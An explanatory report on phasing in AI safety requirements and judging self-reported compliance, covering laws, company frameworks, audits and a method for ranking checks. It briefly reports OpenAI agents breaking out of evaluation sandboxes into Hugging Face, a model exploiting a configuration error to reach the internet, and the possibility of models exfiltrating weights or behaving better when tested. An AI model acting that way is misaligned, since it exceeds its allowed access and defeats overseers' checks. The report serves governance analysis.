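# Phasing in AI safety requirements, and how far to trust self-reported compliance

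## What safety requirements ask for and who reports on them

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated duty that the developer or deployer of an AI system must meet, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Companies began taking on such duties voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since written similar duties into law. Requirements are usually phased in, often starting with a small set of checks before the full obligations apply. Until then, most of the evidence that a developer complies comes from the developer.

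If a developer announces that it meets 90 percent of its safety requirements, that does not mean that 90 percent of the risk is gone. To infer anything about risk from the figure, a reader would have to know who wrote the list, who decided that the developer met each requirement, and on what evidence. The reader would also need to know which requirements are unmet. On a list of fifty, the five unmet requirements could all be late paperwork, or they could include the one that prevents theft of the model. The word "meets" is also ambiguous, since a company may count a requirement as met because it has written a policy, because its staff follow the policy, or because the policy works.

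### From a written duty to a reported result

The protection of model weights shows how much can happen between the setting of a safety requirement and a developer's announcement that it has complied. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model and remove its safeguards. METR therefore notes that a deployed model's safeguards hold only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

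California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that a large frontier developer must publish a description of how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law binds the company to that description, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. A model that copies itself out of the company counts as an insider. The EU therefore sets a minimum level of protection, while California mostly enforces whatever level the company chose to describe.

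The developer then turns the duty into a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. Anthropic published one to meet California's requirement, and it covers the protection of model weights. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold companies to account, and ask what each one commits its company to do.

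Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover the security of model weights, but the protection they describe varies a good deal. In a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it has since replaced, Anthropic aimed for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. xAI claims security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor". For models at its critical risk level, Meta promises protection "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Meta itself is best placed to judge what is commercially practicable for it. All three companies could truthfully report that they secure their weights, even though they protect against different attackers.

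Each requirement also needs a check, which is a procedure for deciding whether a developer meets it. Anthropic's older policy described several checks for weight security, including a "sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". OpenAI's framework, as excerpted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), calls for third-party auditors to validate the company's security controls regularly.

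Suppose a checker uses sampling to test a control that bars anyone from opening the weight store without a second employee's approval. The checker draws sixty entries from the quarter's access log, asks for the approval for each, and counts the entries that have none. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can't detect an access that was never logged. If someone copied the weights through an unlogged access, the developer would get a false pass, meaning it would pass the check without meeting the requirement.

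The evidence of compliance consists of access logs, approvals, encryption settings and reports from hired attackers, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its findings.

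Developers usually describe a safeguard to the public in a line or two of a system card (a published report on a model's tests and safeguards) or a similar launch document. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. By the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, it listed "checkpoint encryption" among the steps it had taken (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). A reader learns from such a line that a control exists. Whether it would stop a thief depends on which copies it covers, who holds the keys, and whether anyone from outside has tried to get around it.

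The developer acts at every point of this chain. It writes the framework, runs the controls, often runs the checks as well, keeps the evidence and publishes the result. Others come in at particular points:

- The deployer is the company that makes a system available for use, and often it is the developer itself. Where a copy of the weights sits on a partner's servers, the partner's security matters as much as the developer's.
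- An evaluator measures some property of a model, a system or an organisation, for instance whether a team of hired attackers can reach the weight store.
- An auditor compares the organisation's records and practices with stated criteria.
- The regulator receives reports and can impose fines, but it sees only what the rules send its way. By Kodama and Chen's account, a signatory of the EU Code must report a theft of weights within five days, whereas California's 15-day duty to report unauthorised access to weights applies where the access leads to death or injury. A quiet theft that hurt nobody might therefore never reach the Californian authority.

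### Self-reports, attestations and audits

A self-report is a statement an organisation makes about its own compliance. Most of what the public knows about AI safety measures comes from self-reports. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had launched a set of research projects and completed an internal report, both goals from its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It says it will grade its own progress openly, which is useful to outsiders, but the grades will still be self-reports.

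An attestation is a self-report that a named person signs and can be held liable for. This liability gives the signer a reason to check the report before signing, though the signature itself adds no evidence. Under SB 53, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a civil penalty, but against the company rather than a signatory.

In an audit, someone outside the organisation examines its compliance against stated criteria, with access to evidence. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses properties of a system or company. The audits they propose do both, with deep access to non-public information. A university group that probes a public chatbot is evaluating it and may learn a lot, but it is not auditing the company. Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify.

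News stories often combine outside findings with companies' reports about themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes, so the repairs are so far self-reported.

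Outside grades can also rest partly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a think-tank, had seven experts grade nine AI companies on safety in July 2026, using public data and information the companies provided. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey.

A compliance percentage is the share of requirements that count as met under a given rule for counting and weighting. Similar percentages can measure different things. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports on scores that SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave to companies on 65 criteria. A score of 0 percent meant that a company's framework did not mention the principle, and 100 percent meant exemplary implementation, although SaferAI was reviewing the written frameworks.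 The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* covers a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. The companies may have run other tests in private, so the 3.6 percent measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing took place.

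The choice of what to count can change the figure just as much. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and evaluation work on Astra met its new security requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained on hold until they did. OpenAI could accurately report full compliance if it counted only the work still running, or a much lower figure if it counted all the work it had planned.

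Readers of the 90 percent announcement presumably want to know about safety maturity, which is how dependably an organisation prevents, detects and corrects dangerous behaviour in its systems, regardless of its paperwork. A compliance percentage is at best indirect evidence of that, and how good the evidence is depends on how requirements were judged to be "met".

### Policy, practice and effect

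A company can have a policy without following it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, and did not do so for its latest releases. This is an allegation, not a regulator's finding. If it is right, a reviewer who scored OpenAI's written commitments would have given it credit for assessments that the public never saw.

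A company can also follow its policy and find that the policy does not work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running its models in sandboxes, environments meant to cut them off from other systems, so on the day of the attack it would have passed a check that covered only whether the sandboxes existed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough.

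OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had also been incomplete before the incident, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Closing that gap requires a different fix from improving a monitor that fails to detect a problem in a run it covers.

It can be hard to tell whether an incident was a failure of practice or the result of an inadequate control. In September 2026, after OpenAI had begun to tighten its network controls, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This could be called a failure of practice, because somebody had not set the controls up as intended, or evidence that the control was never adequate, because a single mistake could defeat it. An auditor could decide between these explanations using the configuration records, which readers of the announcement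 don't have.

For weight security, the checks in Anthropic's older policy match these distinctions fairly well. Independent validation of the threat model checks whether the policy addresses the right attackers. Sampling the access log tests whether staff follow it. Having experts try to steal the weights tests whether it works, at least against attackers with the same skill and time. The apparent lack of any theft so far is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and a company with poor controls may not have faced one yet.

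A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It tries to address directly whether safety measures work. Its advantage over a checklist is that the developer has to explain why the measures are enough, which gives critics specific reasoning to challenge.

### Why phasing and self-reporting go together

A phased scheme starts with a foundation phase, in which only a limited set of checks applies. In the later full phase, all obligations apply, usually with stronger verification. A gate is the condition that a developer or the whole scheme must satisfy to move from the foundation phase to the full phase. It may be just a calendar date, or it may require evidence.

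Developers also use gates internally. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, allows external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level of capability only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in the summer of 2026 while it set higher safety and security requirements, then restarted the run on 28 August. The gate delayed the company's work, but OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when to proceed.

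Early phases lean on self-reports because an audit needs criteria, access to evidence and people competent to judge it, and a new scheme is usually short of all three. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and by giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. A duty to publish also suits a first phase because anyone can check compliance by looking at the company's website, whereas the security of model weights cannot be checked that way.

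Companies that report on their own compliance have an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues point to other industries' record of "checking their own homework", and to the pressure on safety teams to sign off in time for a launch. But they do not think outside audits could fully replace self-reporting immediately, because standards for working with third-party assessors are at an early stage, there are too few auditors, and the most demanding audits they describe are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In the meantime, whistleblower protections, which SB 53 also contains, help a little by giving the authorities a source of information that does not depend on what the company chooses to report.

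Hiring auditors sooner would not alone remove the difficulty. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules and face an uneven balance of power with the companies they assess. An auditor in that position may have little to measure a company against except the company's own framework. In that case, the auditor can establish whether the company follows its framework but not whether the framework is strong enough.

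## Five ways to divide requirements into phases

A scheme can divide safety requirements into a foundation phase and a full phase by date, number of duties, strictness of verification, model capability, or the number of people who can use the model. Most real schemes combine these methods, but considering them separately is useful because they fail in different ways and only some of them help if a dangerous model arrives early.

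### Dates and enforcement powers

A date is the simplest dividing line, and the EU AI Act relies on dates heavily. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), general-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply with the Act's rules for such models. The European Commission could enforce those rules only from 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

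Companies can plan around a date, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a date set in advance doesn't reflect what developers build in the meantime. The EU's timetable also gives the most time to older models, which people were already using when the rules began.

A second way to divide requirements is by how strongly compliance is verified, as happened between August 2025 and August 2026. Developers had the same duties throughout that year, but the Commission depended on what they were willing to tell it. The year was meant to let companies work with the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on meeting the standards. However, a developer who cut corners ran little immediate risk, and the prospect of later enforcement is a weak deterrent when the developer may replace the product within months.

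Three American states have together produced a similar sequence, although no single legislature designed it. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, relies on publication and reporting. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and must normally send the state's emergency services office, every three months, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to California's law, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

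Illinois goes furthest, in two steps. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, according to the National Law Review, large frontier developers need a current disclosure statement on file with the state, giving their corporate identity, certain owners, Illinois locations and regulatory contacts. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. The state will therefore learn from the 2027 statements which companies it is regulating, and the audits a year later should provide some outside evidence of how those companies manage risk.

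A scheme can also use the same check in both phases but make it voluntary in the first and mandatory in the second. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that developers voluntarily share models for outside review up to 30 days before release. Business Standard reports that he thought this step could later become mandatory. This approach gives reviewers practice before the law requires review, but the developers with the most to hide can opt out during the voluntary phase.

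### Required and recommended duties

A scheme that divides by content starts with few duties and adds more. Australia's technical standard for AI in government offers a ready-made division. Its 148 criteria run from planning a system to shutting it down, and it marks 90 as required and 58 as recommended. The required share varies by stage, with 14 of the 18 monitoring criteria required but only nine of the 27 data criteria.

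The list becomes a phased scheme once someone decides when the recommended criteria will become compulsory. Until then, it matters a great deal whether each criterion is required or only recommended. An agency must watermark generated media and announce a system's retirement in advance. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to get past its security and privacy measures, is only recommended, as are mechanisms for returning to the last stable version when an update goes wrong. The required criteria include stress tests, deliberately introduced faults and a search for well-known vulnerabilities, but an agency could meet all 90 without having anyone test the system as a determined attacker would.

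The usual weakness of dividing requirements by content is that the duties that go first tend to be easy to write down and cheap to meet, and they may not be the ones that prevent the worst outcomes. A short first list can still offer decent protection if its drafters choose each item by the harm it would prevent.

### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

Company safety frameworks mostly divide requirements by capability. METR found in 2024 that every policy it studied set capability thresholds and called for stronger security and deployment safeguards as models approached them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

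Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the extra safeguards. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

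The decisive experiment would involve making weapons, so testers use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel to learn which steps need the most help. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common tests were much simpler, such as questions about biology or chemistry. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably well short of the tripwire, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Developers can therefore set the trigger some distance before the tripwire. Even so, a model that seems incapable in testing may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools.

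The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds. The lowest covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests and bounties for people who find ways around them.

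The most demanding threshold concerns models that automate research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so one year at double pace would need an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' daily output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

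On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. A trigger that looks technical therefore depends heavily on forecasting and judgement.

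Outsiders with good access may judge differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the trigger should have gone off sooner, although the delay did no serious harm.

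The "then" half of Anthropic's policy gets weaker as the stakes rise. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself. It would delay development to make the argument it recommends for the industry if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

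OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the same structure, with separate limits for release and development. In the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Both scores took safeguards into account, so a model with very dangerous abilities could still qualify for release if OpenAI judged that its safeguards contained them. OpenAI has since revised the framework but still uses the "high" and "critical" levels.

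### Release to a few users first

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version can be used for ordinary work but refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. This approach divides phases by exposure, meaning how many people can use the part of the model that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

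A limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability, and lets the developer watch what they do and withdraw access. It is less useful for finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of showing the problem at least once. The developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Carefully chosen testers are also likely to behave better than the public. A trial without incidents is therefore modest evidence that a wide release will be safe.

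Counting customers also leaves out the developer's own use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing an internal evaluation, so the number of outside users did not indicate how much harm they could do. Anthropic has since introduced an internal limit. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to speed up further development. This gives staff time to examine the model before it helps build the next one, provided they know what to look for and can extend the wait if they find it.

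The table sets the five dividing lines side by side.

| Dividing line | What changes between phases | What triggers the change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Which duties apply, and to which models | The calendar | A dangerous model arrives before the date, or legislators move the date |
| Content | The number of duties | A decision to make more of them compulsory | An important safeguard stays optional |
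| Verification | Who checks compliance, and with what powers | Usually a date | False passes go unnoticed until outside checks begin |
| Capability | The strength of the safeguards | A test result or a forecast | Tests miss the capability, or the developer recognises it late |
| Exposure | Who can use the model, and for what | Acceptable results with earlier users | The harm needs only a few users, or none outside the company |

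### The case for starting small

Safeguards take time to build. Anthropic has said its security and safety teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for models that needed its third level of protection. A law that imposed every duty at once would probably catch many companies unprepared, and regulators would then have to choose between punishing most of the industry and overlooking the breaches.

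Assessors are scarce too. Anthropic wants outside reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and could survive without work from AI developers. It acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and calls its own arrangement an experiment. The Illinois timetable gives audit firms until 2028 to develop the necessary skills. The delay will help only if people use it to train auditors and agree on methods.

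Developers and lawmakers also learn from trying rules out. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that more than two years of use had taught it a great deal about the approach's benefits and shortcomings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU used company frameworks as a foundation for their rules.

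Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the fullest argument for beginning with imperfect commitments. Nuclear plant operators can quantify risk because they guard against a limited set of accidents that would damage the reactor core. AI developers have no comparable list, and no record of AI-assisted weapons attacks from which to estimate how likely one is. Good evidence may not be available until dangerous systems exist. Karnofsky thinks that people who would delay AI development until risk management matures, and people who would delay regulation until then, both underestimate how long that could take, possibly decades. He would have companies publish rough commitments early and improve them through use, as they do with their products.

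He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument doesn't depend on trusting him, but one part of it does require trust in the companies. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they have left open. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning or that it is making its promises easier to keep, and counting revisions doesn't distinguish the two. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it cited lessons from experience but also dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The EU Code of Practice makes it somewhat easier to tell why a company has revised its framework, since signatories must document the reasons for each change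 and give the AI Office the full text.

Governments find revision harder, because each amendment starts a new political fight. In the same article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that require broad practices, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. SB 53 is close to this model but doesn't require audits. His other 2024 article sketched a sequence in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would then begin to gain importance, and regulation would build on practices that had worked. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied within a year, before there was an established body of auditors. Because lawmakers moved faster than he expected, the first legal phase relies on self-reports even more than his plan would have.

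### If a dangerous model arrives during the first phase

All these arguments concern the readiness of companies, assessors and governments, but the risk may grow before they are ready. A timetable that seemed cautious when legislators agreed on it can be too slow by the time it ends. The Illinois act's first compulsory audits come almost 18 months after its signing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the material behind that analysis, which makes the figure difficult to check, but one of its co-founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

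Karnofsky accepts much of this. He writes that if extremely dangerous capabilities emerge within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments will be good enough to contain them. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the criticism further by asking what tripwires a careful person might have written in 2020, such as "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior." It argues that models have now set off all or nearly all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. Tripwires are easier to write in hindsight, and one worded that loosely could be set off by harmless odd behavior in a test. But the post identifies a real danger that people will get used to each new capability and raise the threshold after a model has crossed it.

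Of the five ways to divide requirements, capability answers the objection most directly, because a dangerous capability triggers the stronger requirements whenever it appears. A model that crosses the threshold in a scheme's second month faces them that month. For this to work, testers have to notice the capability in time, the safeguards have to exist by then, and the developer has to stop if they don't. METR's disagreement with Anthropic casts some doubt on the first condition, and Anthropic's refusal to guarantee safety at the highest level casts doubt on the other two. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under a voluntary framework, developers have to be willing, because nothing requires them to do so.

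Limiting exposure gives a partial answer. Unlike capability thresholds, it can reduce harm even when the tests were wrong. If evaluators underestimate a model that only a hundred vetted people can use, fewer people can exploit the mistake. The limit does little against a thief who copies the weights, or against a model that causes harm while the developer is still testing it.

Phasing in requirements by date does not by itself protect the public before they take effect. Phasing them in by content protects the public during that period only if the early duties include those that prevent severe harm. If verification is phased in, the duties may apply in full from the start, but outsiders are least able to discover a breach during the phase-in period.

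A law can make up for some of this by putting a capability trigger inside a scheme that otherwise phases in requirements by date, as the EU Code does. Signatories must define levels of risk, including at least one that no model has yet reached, and forecast when their models will pass the highest level reached so far. They must allow a margin for capabilities that their tests missed, and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. These commitments dated from August 2025, so on paper a dangerous model in the first year would have been subject to the full requirement. But the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, so for that year the developer in practice decided whether to proceed.

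The American laws leave a different gap because their stricter duties depend on a developer's size. In California and Illinois, these duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of a model's danger because a new company could train a highly capable model well before reaching that threshold. SB 53 would require such a company to report critical safety incidents, but not yet to publish a framework for preventing them.

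## Choosing and testing the first set of checks

However a scheme divides its requirements, its designers must decide which checks come first, because each one they include leaves less room for others. A simple calculation can help them choose, but it needs figures that nobody has measured well for AI.

### Ranking checks by the harm they prevent

The designers begin by listing candidate checks. For each one they estimate three quantities:

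- r, the risk reduction, is how much expected harm would fall if the check caught every breach of the requirement and the developer then repaired it.
- c is the cost of running the check, for the assessor and the developer together.
- f, the false-pass rate, is the share of systems in breach that pass anyway.

They also mark each check's prerequisites, meaning anything that must exist before the check can work. Then they rank the checks by r(1 − f)/c and work down the list until the budget runs out. Since 1 − f is the share of breaches the check catches, the formula gives the harm prevented per unit of cost.

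The numbers in this example are invented. In check A, a panel reviews a developer's written argument that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The potential harm is large, so r = 10, but the panel would miss many bad arguments, so f = 0.6. In check B, a tester tries to open the store of model weights with one employee's credentials. For this check, r = 6 and f = 0.1. Each check costs 2. Check A scores 10 × 0.4 / 2 = 2.0 and check B scores 6 × 0.9 / 2 = 2.7, so B goes first even though A addresses the greater harm.

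A prerequisite can reverse that order. The tester in check B can only try the weight stores that the developer has listed, so the developer first needs a complete inventory of its copies. If the inventory costs 2 and prevents no harm by itself, B and the inventory together score 5.4 / 4 = 1.35, which is lower than A's score. But other checks may need the same inventory. Suppose check C, which tests whether someone can reach the stores from outside the company's network, has r = 8, f = 0.1 and c = 2. The inventory, B and C together cost 6 and prevent 5.4 + 7.2 = 12.6, for a score of 2.1. Replacing B with A in this package would cost the same and prevent only 11.2. Designers therefore need to compare whole packages of checks, because ranking checks individually undervalues a prerequisite that several of them share.

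That sum is right only if B and C stop different thieves. If both would stop the same thief, whichever is chosen second adds less than its score suggests, so the designers should estimate its r again after choosing the first.

For AI, errors in the estimates can easily exceed the gap between two scores. If the panel's false-pass rate were 0.4, A would score 3.0 and overtake B. r is even harder to estimate because of the lack of past AI-assisted attacks, which Karnofsky pointed out. Costs can also change. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture considers human oversight of AI unsustainable after cuts. A test before release is mostly a one-off expense, but the cost of human review grows with every decision the system makes.

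So the second decimal place of a score is meaningless. The calculation is still worth doing with a range for each estimate, because a check that ranks near the top across the whole range is a safe early choice. If the ranking depends on one disputed estimate, the designers know to measure that next.

### What makes a check valid

The best way to learn f is to try the check on systems whose condition the testers already know. A scheme can reasonably call a check validated once that check has passed four tests.

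Different assessors should reach the same result on the same system, and clearly more often than they would by chance. Two assessors who each passed 90 percent of systems at random would still agree 82 percent of the time, so a high rate of raw agreement can mislead.

The check should also fail systems that are known to be unsafe. Testers can plant faults, such as an unlogged route to the weights, and count how many the check misses. If it misses two out of 20, the estimated false-pass rate is 10 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 percent. The check should pass safe systems as well, since one that failed every system would catch every breach but couldn't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

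Finally, systems that pass a check should later have fewer incidents than those that fail. This is the hardest test to run for catastrophic risks because catastrophes are rare. Researchers would have to rely on near misses and lesser failures, and hope that these have causes similar to those of catastrophes.

No check on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models appears to have passed all four. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, finds no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Methods for measuring loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development, are even less mature. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over a capability threshold suggests that assessors have trouble agreeing even when they have good access. An unsafe model could also pass a test by recognising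 it and behaving better during it.

Checks on weight security are closer to validation, because testers can plant faults and see whether the check finds them. Some evidence from ordinary cybersecurity also applies, although most of it involves criminals, who are different opponents from a state intelligence service. Assessors can easily agree on whether a company has published a required document, but nobody has shown that publication predicts incidents.

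### Cyber Essentials

The best-studied small first set of checks comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014 that certifies organisations for basic cybersecurity. It began when a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but had not used advanced techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt security updates.

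The designers then narrowed their focus to attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. Other experts proposed many more controls. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the designers asked whether each one would make a tangible difference against such attacks, and considered that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for organisations. They kept to the original five. This method is close to the ranking rule, although they don't appear to have put numbers on it.

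Organisations can choose between two levels of Cyber Essentials certification. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, the basic level combines self-assessment with an independent audit, and the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds more rigorous technical testing of the same controls. The higher level therefore lowers f without changing the requirements.

An impact evaluation for the UK government cites 2015 research by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without them. This is good evidence that the controls work, but it doesn't show whether certified organisations have them in place.

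The second kind is insurance data. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, and presents this as proof that the scheme works. The evidence is unusually direct for a safety scheme because it compares results with later incidents, but it falls short of proof. Organisations that seek a certificate were probably more careful to begin with. Some also receive free insurance with the certificate, as CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) notes, and a small firm that didn't seek out a policy may be less likely to claim on it. Comparing similar firms with similar policies would show how much of the 92 percent is due to the controls.

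### The US government's minimum practices

The American government's first set covers its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must do seven things:

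1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Write an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

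OMB calls these an "initial baseline" and gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document them or safely stop using the system. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

Most of the practices specify a process but not the result it should achieve. The memorandum requires a test but sets no minimum score. An agency could apparently record a poor result, have an official sign to accept the risk, and still comply. It could then pass a check of its paperwork whether or not the system performed well.

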